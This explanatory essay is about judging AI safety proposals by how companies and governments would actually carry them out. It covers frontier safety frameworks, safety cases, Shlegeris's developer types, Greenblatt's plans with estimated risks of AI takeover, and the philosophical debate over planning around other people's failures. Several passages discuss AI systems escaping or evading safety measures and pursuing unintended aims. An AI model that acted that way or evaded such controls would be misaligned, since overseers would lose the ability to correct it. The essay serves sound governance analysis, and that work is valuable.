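# Judging AI safety proposals by how their likely implementers would carry them out

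## Why it matters who carries out a safety proposal

Proposals for making artificial intelligence safe include training methods, tests, company policies and laws. The people who propose these measures usually want them to work. The companies and governments that carry them out also want other things, such as revenue or a lead over competitors, so a measure that would do a lot of good if its proposers carried it out may do much less when these organisations do. Judging a proposal by its likely implementation means estimating its effect when carried out by the organisations that would adopt it.

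In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) pledged to stop training more capable models, or to hold back their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements it had set for them. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026. Had the pledge still been in force when it was needed, staff would first have had to conclude, probably from conflicting test results, that the new model was dangerous enough for it to apply. They would also have had to admit that the safeguards were inadequate. Management would then have had to pause while competitors kept training, when it could have rewritten the policy instead. A pause depends on every one of these decisions, and the wording of the pledge doesn't determine any of them.

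Some of the benefit can come earlier. Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with leading it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, since the policy required them for certain models. That also depended on people inside the company treating the rule as binding.

### Proposers and implementers

The proposer is the person or group that designs or argues for a safety measure. The implementer is the company, agency or government that would carry it out. One organisation can be both. Anthropic partly was in 2023, although it modelled its policy on a general scheme from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a research nonprofit now called METR. More often the two are separate, and their aims can differ in several ways.

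The implementer may not believe the proposer about the danger. Someone who thinks highly capable AI is decades away has little reason to pay for protection against it now. Or the two may worry about different dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies, most of which list biological weapons among the threats they plan for. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, lists malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

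Commercial interest is the most obvious difference. Safeguards take staff time and computing power, and a filter that blocks questions about pathogens will annoy some honest biologists.

Companies are quite open about their fear of rivals. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects their statements. Google DeepMind writes that its policy would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI considers "marginal risk", roughly the danger a model adds to what already exists. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in 2023 that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, but by 2026 one of its executives saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Such a company might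 share all of the proposer's concerns and still hold back, because acting alone is expensive and may barely lower the total risk.

A government that sees AI as a contest with another country will weigh any measure that slows its own companies against the risk of falling behind. Anthropic complained in 2026 that policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little progress at the US federal level.

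Even implementers who agree with a proposal may lack the capacity to carry it out. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to keep the most capable state hackers from stealing an AI model, and considers it "currently not possible" to meet. A company also can't reliably stop at a limit if it can't tell whether it has crossed it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models give real help with biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

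### What a safety framework contains

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train the most capable AI models of their time. A safety framework is a frontier AI company's published policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

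Most frameworks rest on "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The company first works out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must have stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2023 was a 50% success rate on a set of tasks chosen to reveal early signs that a model could copy itself and keep itself running.

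The company runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether the model is near a threshold. These often include red-teaming, where people act as attackers. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company must have two kinds of safeguard. One protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The other limits misuse by customers through filters, monitoring or checks on who gets access. If the safeguards aren't ready, the conditions for halting require the company to hold back the release or stop development.

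| Element of a framework | What the company undertakes to do | Frameworks that include it, of 12 (METR, December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Full elicitation | Test in a way that doesn't understate what the model can do | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | Set out when and how often it will test | 9 |
| Weight security | Protect the model from theft | 11 |
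| Deployment safeguards | Limit misuse of the model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Hold back a model if safeguards aren't ready | 9 |
| Halting development | Stop building a model if safeguards aren't ready | 8 |
| Accountability | Arrange oversight of how it follows the policy | 12 |
| Updates | Revise the policy from time to time | 12 |

All twelve companies included terms for changing their policies, and four did not promise to stop development. The two figures for commitments to halt are probably too high by now, because reviewers quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause.

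A count like this also treats strong and weak versions of an element alike. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm the model would be likely to cause. The same model could therefore cross the first and not the second. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a model had crossed either threshold, since companies often rely on private tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, reviewers judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth". They pointed to missing numerical thresholds, too few truly independent audits and unclear authority over decisions.

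### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system's risk is acceptably low in one particular use. A company could use one to show that a new model meets the terms of its framework, which applies across the company's models. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues divide a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. They describe a process in which the writer sends the case to a red team, which either returns it with objections or passes it to the decision-maker. They add that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model.

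Safety cases are much older than the AI industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It also describes a failure called "paper safety", in which people write the case to confirm a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers are heading towards this by writing safety cases mainly around the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, argue from design choices made throughout development, and test flights are only one part of the case.

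Whether a safety case is a real check or a formality depends a good deal on who reads it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no established way to check, before release, a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable. The usual proposal to fill this gap is third-party review, in which an outside body examines a company's safety claims or conduct.

### Technical proposals, voluntary commitments and laws

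The same safeguard can be a technical proposal, a voluntary commitment or a law. As a technical proposal, a filter that blocks questions about weapons can be described, tested and published by researchers, but nobody has to use it. Anthropic made a voluntary commitment when it put such protection into its safety framework as a condition for releasing certain models. The company chose the terms and could change them, though that would somewhat harm its reputation. A law removes that choice, at least formally, and adds a second implementer, the agency that has to enforce it.

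Some of the safety commitments that AI companies write for themselves now have legal force. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, describes company frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, which must describe how they set their thresholds. Each developer therefore has a legal duty to follow a framework, much of which it writes itself. For this reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines what the documents commit each company to do.

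Bills seem easier to pass when they require what companies already do. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared US state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This pattern fits two explanations. Voluntary commitments may have made regulation easier to introduce, as Anthropic says it hoped, or companies' existing practices may have limited what legislators would ask of them.

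### Older versions of the question

Political philosophers worried about implementers long before anyone regulated software. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume discussed political writers' maxim that, when designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who acts only in his private interest. Hume accepted the maxim but found it odd because it is false as a description of people. He thought most people are more honest in private life than in public life. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from Hume.

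He attributed this to how people behave in groups. Concern for honour restrains a person acting alone, but a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever serves it, and soon stops minding what opponents think. Voting makes this worse, because if self-interest moves only a majority of an assembly, the whole assembly acts as if nobody in it cared about the public. Something similar could happen in an AI company if many employees worry about catastrophe but the people with the deciding votes do not.

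Hume wanted designers of government to consider the separate interest of each body and divide power so that each served the public by pursuing its own interest. His example was the House of Commons, which controlled the money and could have taken over the British constitution. It held back, he argued, because the Crown had so many well-paid offices to hand out that most members did better under the existing arrangement. Critics of his maxim that governments should be designed as if everyone were a knave object that such rules turn people into knaves.

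The American political scientist Michael Lipsky found that policy could go astray even when nobody carrying it out had bad motives. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion. He argued that their decisions, their routines and the ways they find to cope with pressure in effect become the policy. Many had taken their jobs in order to serve. Faced with large classes, huge caseloads and too little money, they developed ways of processing people in bulk, and in time they lowered their expectations to match.

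The testing teams at an AI company are in a somewhat similar position. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its RSP, which includes an October 2024 review of how well it had followed the policy in the first year. One round of evaluations had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every instance, which is surely right about the delay. The weak tests matter more, because a test that understates a model's ability can miss a threshold. As part of its response, the company lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. That may well have been sensible, but it also meant changing the rule to fit the practice, much as Lipsky would have expected.

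In *What if we solve AI safety but no one cares*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, someone asked how to get companies to use a complete solution to AI safety if one appeared next year. One reply was fairly hopeful that companies would adopt a method that also fixed the everyday faults of current models, because it would pay for itself. Another writer thought the outcome would depend on the price. Companies would adopt a cheap solution as a selling point, but their version might "become its very opposite", as happens when software firms adopt fashionable methods in name only. They would avoid an expensive one, unless the richest companies saw a chance to get rid of smaller competitors by lobbying to make it compulsory. The writer feared that both could happen together, leaving a mandatory corporate version of safety that "preserves some of the rituals but ignores the inconvenient critical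 parts".

This was a guess in a forum thread, with no data behind it. But it is more useful than plain pessimism, because it ties different kinds of failure to how much the measure would burden the implementer, which a proposer can estimate in advance.

### Where a proposal can change

A proposal can change at several points between design and practice. At the start, an implementer may adopt only some parts of it (selective adoption). In day-to-day work, staff may not follow the organisation's formal policy, a gap that sociologists call decoupling. The company may also present work as making AI safer when it does little to achieve that, which critics call safetywashing. Later, a commitment may become burdensome, and the company has to decide whether to keep, revise or drop it.

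When governments are involved, companies can also influence the rules before and after they become binding. In regulatory capture, an industry's efforts turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. A measure can also work as designed but be used for another purpose. For example, a technique for controlling what a model says can be used for censorship.

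## Estimating a proposal's effect under different implementers

To estimate what a measure would achieve in different hands, a proposer can list the types of implementer that might take it up, judge how likely each type is, and estimate how much of the measure each would deliver. The expected effect is then:

*E* = Σ (*p* × *B* × *d*) − *S*

For each type of implementer, *p* is the probability that the measure ends up with that type. *B* is the benefit if someone carried the measure out in full, and *d* is the share of that benefit the type would deliver, between 0 and 1. Σ means adding up the results for all types. *S* covers side effects such as false reassurance. Whether a proposer ought to plan around other people's failures at all is a separate, moral question.

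Economists have used a simpler version of this estimate for decades. Richard Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, argued that policymakers should pick the policy with the highest net benefit multiplied by its chance of adoption. He reviewed ten US environmental proposals from the 1970s. Some failed despite serious support, so he thought it too crude to label each proposal either feasible or infeasible. Every bill that passed did something to soften the losses of those it would hurt, and the bills that failed did less on average. Ten cases can't establish that this is why the bills passed, though it seems likely to have helped.

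Zeckhauser also pointed out that after a law passes, an agency has to implement it and the courts have to uphold it, and a version that passes more easily may do worse at those stages. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 left standards to an administrator's discretion, and industry could then pressure the administrator. A proposer who softens a measure to get it adopted may therefore reduce how much of it is carried out.

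Side effects are easy to forget because they often happen outside the measure itself. A company whose model has passed a weak test may release it sooner than it would have without a test. Promises can also displace laws. One of Zeckhauser's failed bills, a 1970 tax on lead, died in committee after the oil industry promised to reduce the lead in petrol. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore a case in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safer, every company learns of it, and a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before. This could happen if developers responded to the extra safety by building more powerful systems, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster.

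### Four types of developer

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris describes four situations an AI developer might be in. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and is mainly concerned with misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

The "safety case" regime is the most cautious. Shlegeris takes this to mean that the developer wants the chance of its AIs escaping in the first year of use to be below 1%, and below 5% even if the AIs try hard to get around the safety measures. He doubts that developers will hold themselves to this standard under competitive pressure.

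A rushed reasonable developer takes the danger seriously but is too hurried to implement safety measures carefully or err on the side of caution. A rushed unreasonable developer is bad at implementing safety measures and won't put much effort into them. A developer in an existential war considers losing to its enemy as bad as losing control to its own AI, so it will accept much larger risks.

Two developers might carry out the same small part of a measure for different reasons. A reasonable developer lacks time, so a quicker version of the measure would help. An unreasonable one may have time but no interest, and evidence that the danger is real would then help more than a quicker version. A developer can also change type, for instance when a rival catches up.

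### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A strict measure would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 60 percentage points if carried out in full, and an easier one would cut it by 15. The implementer may be careful, rushed or indifferent, roughly matching Shlegeris's first three types.

| Implementer | Probability | Share of strict measure delivered | Expected cut from strict measure | Share of cheap measure delivered | Expected cut from cheap measure |
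|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rushed | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Indifferent | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Total | 1 | | 10.2 | | 11.4 |

The cheap measure has the higher expected benefit, although with an ideal implementer it would do only a quarter as much good as the strict measure. If the probabilities were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the strict measure would have the higher expected benefit, at 21 points to 12.6.

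The ranking changes well before that. If the rushed type stays at 40% and probability moves from the indifferent type to the careful one, the two measures tie when the careful type reaches 12.5%, up from 10%. Nobody can estimate the temperament of AI companies that precisely. Side effects could also change the ranking. If rushed companies took the cheap measure as a reason to drop other precautions worth four points, its total would fall to 9.8 and the strict measure would win.

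So the totals aren't much use as forecasts, but the table does show which kinds of companies account for each measure's benefit. Nearly all of the cheap measure's benefit comes from rushed and indifferent companies, so anyone defending it needs evidence about how those companies behave.

The example also assumes that the proposer has only one attempt. Zeckhauser worked out what happens when a second attempt is possible. Suppose a strict law worth 60 points has a 15% chance of passing and a modest law worth 15 points has a 70% chance. With one attempt, the modest law is slightly better, at 10.5 points to 9. If the proposer can try the other law after a failure, without losing time or goodwill, starting with the strict law yields 17.9 points and starting with the modest one yields 13.2. This assumes that no further law follows the first success. If a modest law could serve as a base for a stricter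 one, starting with the modest law looks better again, provided that nobody undoes it. That assumption is shaky for voluntary commitments, as Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause suggests.

### What ten employees could deliver

Most of Shlegeris's essay is about one version of the rushed unreasonable developer. The company occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do. As in many startups, staff can start projects without much permission, but these ten have little political capital. They can continue only while the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them.

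Their safety measures therefore have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also have to be easy for everyone else to follow, because the company will reverse anything that makes other people's work harder. Measures that only the ten themselves have to follow can be as elaborate as they like. Shlegeris thinks they could reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful, especially if researchers elsewhere produced work they could use.

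Several commenters thought this too hopeful, in part because of its assumptions about computing power. Ten people among a thousand researchers might expect 1% of the company's computing power, but one commenter guessed they would get 0.3%, because the company would consider their work less useful than other research. Another doubted that a rushed company would spend 3% of an enormous budget on a topic it didn't care about. The disagreement over computing power probably matters least, because the commenter who guessed 0.3% also thought that would be enough for useful work.

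The same commenter mainly objected that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work. Even finding out what is happening in a large company means bothering busy colleagues, and information flows badly by default. Shlegeris replied that the commenter was relying too much on experience of Google, whose production systems are unusually complicated. The commenter conceded that the ten might manage some after-the-fact monitoring of the company's own use of AI, particularly if the company found the results useful for other purposes.

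Other commenters described ways the company could shut the ten out. It could keep its teams separate, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment. If AI automated most of the work, a small trusted group could run the most advanced project in secret. The company might also block research that made it look dangerous. Several people thought the choice of employees would matter a great deal, and Shlegeris's side agreed that some of the ten would need unusual energy and political skill.

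In the worked example, an indifferent company delivers 60% of the less demanding measure. If it delivered less than 44%, the strict measure would be the better choice even with the original probabilities. The commenters' doubts make that plausible, although they rest on experience and guesswork about companies in general. The argument for less demanding measures is weaker if they are less demanding only in computing power. A measure that uses almost none but requires forty engineers to change their habits is hard for ten people with no authority to carry out.

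### Political will and lead time

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) sorts situations by how much political will there is and how much lead time that will provides for safety work. Greenblatt also expects few strong safety cases if powerful AI arrives soon.

In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in AI abilities. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for a focused effort. In Plan C, the leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on reducing misalignment. In Plan D, much as in Shlegeris's case of ten employees, a small team has limited computing power and little support from its institution. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the priority is to create some political will.

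Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI systems taking control at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, gives Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D as about 45%. By these estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk by 38 percentage points, or 84%. These are one researcher's judgements, and Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction. The difference between the plans also combines two effects, because political will leads people to apply existing measures and gives them time to develop new ones.

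Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where people inside the companies matter most. The head of CeSIA objects that this approach treats political will as fixed when advocates could raise it. In the formula, advocacy changes the probabilities of the implementer types, which could matter a lot. With the invented numbers, the strict measure gains 10.8 points and the cheap one only 1.2 when 20 points of probability move from the indifferent type to the careful one. Extra political will is therefore much more valuable when someone has a strict measure ready to use.

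How far advocates can raise it is harder to say. The CeSIA essay counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or AI with human-level general abilities, a number that has doubled roughly every five and a half months. It also cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective persuasion methods researchers have measured, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay's author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. The two positions differ mainly on whether Plans A and B are likely enough, or easy enough to make likely, to justify the effort. In July 2026 Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario for Plan A that depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029.

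### Measures that need many people to agree

The share of a proposal's intended effect that its implementers deliver may depend on dozens of small decisions. The classic study of this is Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation*, first published in 1973. It follows a project in Oakland, California, in which the federal Economic Development Administration paid for an aircraft hangar and a terminal. The agency expected a private company to lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. *The EDA in Oakland*, a later account of the study, reports that the money was available, local people seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky found causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", such as the need to maintain agreements after people had reached them.

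If a programme needs 70 separate agreements and each has a 99% chance, the chance of getting all of them is 0.99 to the 70th power, or just under half. At 95% each, the chance is under 3%, and at 90% it is about one in 1,600. A programme can therefore fail even when each party is nearly certain to agree.

Multiplying the chances of each agreement gives the programme's chance of success only if the agreements are independent, which they rarely are. If all 70 depended on the support of one official, and that support was 99% certain, the programme would succeed 99% of the time. If each agreement had a 99% chance but no two ever failed together, the programme's chance could be as low as 30%. People also try again after a refusal. If each agreement has a 90% chance and each refusal allows one more independent attempt at the same odds, the chance of getting each agreement rises to 99%, and the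 programme's chance rises from one in 1,600 to almost a half. Negotiators can also bundle the agreements into, for example, seven packages, which would all go through 93% of the time if each had an independent 99% chance. Early agreements can also make other people more willing to agree later.

Dependence between decisions is a good reason to separate implementers by type before multiplying probabilities. In another invented example, a safety measure needs five good decisions. Half of all companies are committed and get each decision right 95% of the time, while the other half do so 45% of the time. The average is 70%, and 0.7 to the fifth power gives a 17% chance of success. But the committed companies succeed 77% of the time and the others 2%, so the correct overall figure is 40%. The first figure is too low because a company that has made one good decision is more likely to make the next.

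*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities in Pressman and Wildavsky's model and concluded that the model fits only one special kind of implementation. It added that success may require organisations to depend on one another. *The thesis of incongruent implementation* (Hupe, 2011) noted that policymakers still commonly held the underlying view, although researchers had hardly investigated it since a critique in 1982. The Oakland story remains good evidence that routine obstacles can stop a well-funded project, but the figure of just under a half is an illustration. The model also treats every missing agreement as fatal, when many would only delay or shrink a programme.

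*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* applies the same reasoning to Google's safety plan of April 2025. The essay lists eight conditions and argues that the plan fails if any one of them fails. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold 43% of the time. But some of the conditions can be met in more than one way. One holds if Google can align the AI it would use to help align later systems, or if misalignment turns out to be easy to spot. If two routes are independent and each has a 70% chance of working, there is a 91% chance that at least one works. The second route would add much less if both needed approval from the same reluctant manager.

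### The safety-usefulness tradeoff

The formula takes the share delivered as given. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, also by Shlegeris, tries to explain what determines that share. In this model, a developer can make an AI system safer by giving up some of the system's usefulness, but will give up only a limited amount, called its safety budget. Within that budget, the developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost.

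People who want more safety can develop better techniques, so that the same sacrifice by the company reduces risk more. Or they can get the company to sacrifice more. A small increase means getting it to adopt more measures, and a large one might mean persuading it not to train or release a model.

The model best fits a rushed reasonable developer, which shares the proposer's beliefs and values but thinks it would be disastrous if a less careful rival caught up. It will gladly adopt a technique that gives more safety for the same delay. A larger budget is more doubtful, because if the developer already balances the danger from its own AI correctly against the danger from its rival's, pressing it to slow down further would increase the total risk. Shlegeris also concludes that helping such a developer make faster progress leads it to devote more to safety, since extra speed becomes less valuable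 to it. He thinks the effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to other companies.

It can also fit a developer that cares much less about the danger, if people who do care can bargain with it directly. For example, employees might threaten to quit. The company gives up least by agreeing to a fixed budget for safety measures and letting the employees choose the measures. They will choose those they think reduce risk most within that budget, and because they work there, they can see whether the company follows through.

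Shlegeris thinks the model fails when the pressure comes from third parties with other beliefs or priorities. The company will then do the least that will satisfy them. If its critics are employees who haven't thought much about the subject, it will adopt whatever calms them down. Outside risk assessors have to justify their conclusions to an audience, so they and the company will concentrate on what the assessors can defend. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, partly based on how easily outsiders can check them, and companies will lobby to change the text of the law.

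A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would avoid much of this, because each company could look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. Shlegeris doesn't expect such a law to work. He expects companies to impose risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than argue about the exact cap. If companies have to prove that their risk is below some limit, he expects to find their assessments wrong more often than he finds the limit too high.

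Cost alone can be a poor predictor of whether companies will adopt a safety measure. A cheap and effective measure may not be adopted because no regulator understands it, while a company adopts a costlier and less useful one that its critics can easily recognise. Shlegeris suggests judging a measure by its political feasibility, meaning how much effort it would take to get companies to adopt it. This depends partly on cost, but also on whether outsiders can understand the request and check the result, and on which groups happen to like it. Anyone who makes a company more eager to reduce risk, or to appear to reduce it, still has to direct that eagerness towards measures that work.

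He still thinks a few insiders using techniques that need few resources may account for an important part of the reduction in risk, but since writing about the ten employees he has become less keen on that route and more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. He also worries that thinking from the companies' point of view has made him focus too much on what people can do with little influence.

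### Questions for policymakers

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, takes a different approach that needs no probabilities. It tells policymakers to look for the conditions that must be true for a proposal to work. It suggests asking which risks matter, who should have primary oversight, who is supposed to do each task and whether they can, and whether the proposed tools would achieve the proposal's aims.

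Narayanan and colleagues applied these questions to five US proposals, including OpenAI's 2023 account of its own approach and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Four of the five assumed that the government had enough skilled staff for technical work such as setting standards. Four also assumed that there were outside auditors with the capacity and access to check AI systems, and four that developers could turn general guidance into practice. They doubt some of these assumptions, citing research on auditing that found auditors who weren't independent and standards with a poorly defined scope.

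The question about tools corresponds to the benefit *B* in the formula, and the one about who does each task corresponds roughly to the share delivered, *d*. But CSET mostly asks whether people are able to do their part, while Shlegeris's types also differ in whether they want to. Narayanan and colleagues do discuss political will, mainly as something governments need in order to hire technical staff and confront companies that resist regulation. An implementer can be capable at first and lose interest later. OpenAI's 2023 proposal gave the work of aligning very advanced AI to its Superalignment team, which no longer exists.

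CSET's method is easier to use than the formula because a policymaker can find out, without estimating anything, that a proposal depends on auditors who don't exist. But it can't settle a choice between a strict measure that might fail and a modest one that probably won't. Its most practical advice is to invest in conditions that several proposals share, since a good supply of independent auditors would help whichever proposal became law. Shared conditions are a weakness, though, for a government that adopts several proposals in case one fails, because proposals that rely on the same auditors will all fail if those auditors can't get access to the companies' systems.

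## Whether a proposal's best use or its likely use should count

Estimating what implementers would actually deliver means planning around their failures, and it's reasonable to question whether a proposer should do that. If a company ought to carry out a good safety measure in full, its unwillingness may seem a poor reason to offer it a weaker one. Moral philosophers have debated a similar question since the 1970s, mostly about individuals who could do the best thing but won't.

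### Professor Procrastinate

The philosopher Holly Smith published the original version of the best-known case in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986 with a version in which a journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, even though he could. That is the worst outcome, because the journal gets no review. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate review.

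Possibilists think he should accept, because they hold that people should do whatever belongs to the best series of acts they can perform over their lives, and he can accept and then write. Actualists think he should decline, because they compare what would really happen after each choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree completely about what he is able to do. They disagree about whether his future laziness should affect what he ought to do now.

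The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. If someone's life depended on the book review, possibilists would still say that the reviewer has a duty to accept, even if he knows he won't write it. They usually reply that he also has a conditional duty to decline if he won't write the review.

Critics of actualism object that it excuses people from their duties because of their own bad character. The encyclopedia gives the extreme example of a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, yet actualists have to say that he should kill one person today.

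Jackson and Pargetter softened this by holding that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write. These claims are consistent because a duty to do two things together need not include a duty to do either alone. A surgeon ought to cut a patient open and sew him up again, but it doesn't follow that she ought to cut him open if she won't sew him up. Procrastinate can also avoid violating either duty, because his reason for declining is that he wouldn't write, and Jackson and Pargetter point out in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) that this reason would disappear if he did accept and write.

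The debate usually assumes that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do, whether or not anyone knows it. Someone who must choose without knowing this fact has to rely on probabilities. Suppose that his review is worth 10, a substitute's is worth 6 and no review is worth 0. Accepting then has a higher expected value than declining if there is more than a 60% chance that he will write the review.

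### When somebody else will fail

A proposer is more like the journal's editor. She can't write Procrastinate's review for him, and she may have no way to make him write it. If she knows he won't write it, she should ask someone else, and she can still think he would be wrong to let her down.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a friend whom Procrastinate asks whether he should agree to write a review. Some possibilists think he has a duty to accept but that the friend should tell him to decline, because she also has to do the best she can, and nothing she says will get the review written. So possibilists and actualists can recommend the same thing when the person choosing is not the person who will fail.

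The philosopher David Estlund (2014), in *Utopophobia*, gives the example of a teenager whose school requires him to arrive on time. His parents may feel that this is impossible because he will linger in front of the mirror whatever they do. They may well be unable to get him there on time, but the school's rule applies to him, and he could easily get there himself. Similarly, an AI company may be able to pause its training even though no outside researcher could get it to. The researcher has to plan around the company's refusal, but the company is still responsible for refusing.

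Changing the case in this way raises a problem of honesty. The possibilist's friend tells Procrastinate that he ought to decline, which she believes to be false. A proposer who publicly recommends a modest measure could similarly give the false impression that it is all a company ought to do. The proposer can avoid this by saying that the company should adopt the strict measure and, if it won't, should at least adopt the modest one, although some companies will remember only the second part.

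When a company writes its own commitments, it is both the editor and Procrastinate. It can't treat its later unwillingness as an outside fact, as a researcher can, especially if it could bind itself now. Philosophers called securitists build their view on this point, holding that a person's future failure should count only if nothing the person decides now would prevent it.

### Standards that nobody will meet

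Political philosophers have a similar dispute about whole societies. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls began with ideal theory, which asks what a perfectly just society would be like. It assumes full compliance. *Ideal and nonideal theory* (2015) quotes the passage where Rawls explains this to mean that everyone acts justly and does their part. Nonideal theory deals with partial compliance and includes subjects such as punishment. Rawls started with the ideal because he thought it would give a deeper understanding of justice and make these harder problems easier to understand.

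The assumption that everyone will comply suits some questions better than others. Simon Cabulea May (2021) points out in *Why Strict Compliance?* that someone arguing for a particular tax code, speed limit or workplace safety rule shouldn't presume that everybody will obey it. Most AI safety proposals are rules of this kind.

Estlund nevertheless defends standards that nobody is likely to meet. He grants that people have no duty to do what they can't do, but he thinks they can do many things that they never will. His test is whether they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), Estlund imagines Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to bring himself to do anything else. Estlund argues that Bill's selfishness doesn't excuse him, and that it wouldn't excuse anyone even if the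 whole human race were equally selfish. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood argues that this objection to appeals to human nature fails, though he thinks it points towards another way of resisting them.

A company that doesn't know how to protect its models from the most capable state hackers has a real excuse under Estlund's test. A company that could stop training a model but would lose customers is closer to Bill. It may still have a defence, because Estlund also grants, for the sake of argument, that a standard can be mistaken if it demands too great a sacrifice. If its rivals carried on, a pause might ruin the company and barely reduce the danger. But the company has to show that the sacrifice would be unreasonable, which it can't do just by refusing to make it.

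Even so, a demanding standard may still be a bad plan. Estlund discusses an economy imagined by the political theorist Joseph Carens, in which taxes make all incomes equal but people still try to earn as much as they can before tax. Justice might require a society to build such an economy and comply with it, but the society shouldn't build it if people would in fact stop working hard. Estlund calls an institutional proposal that ignores how people will actually behave "worthless".

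### Half-adopted proposals

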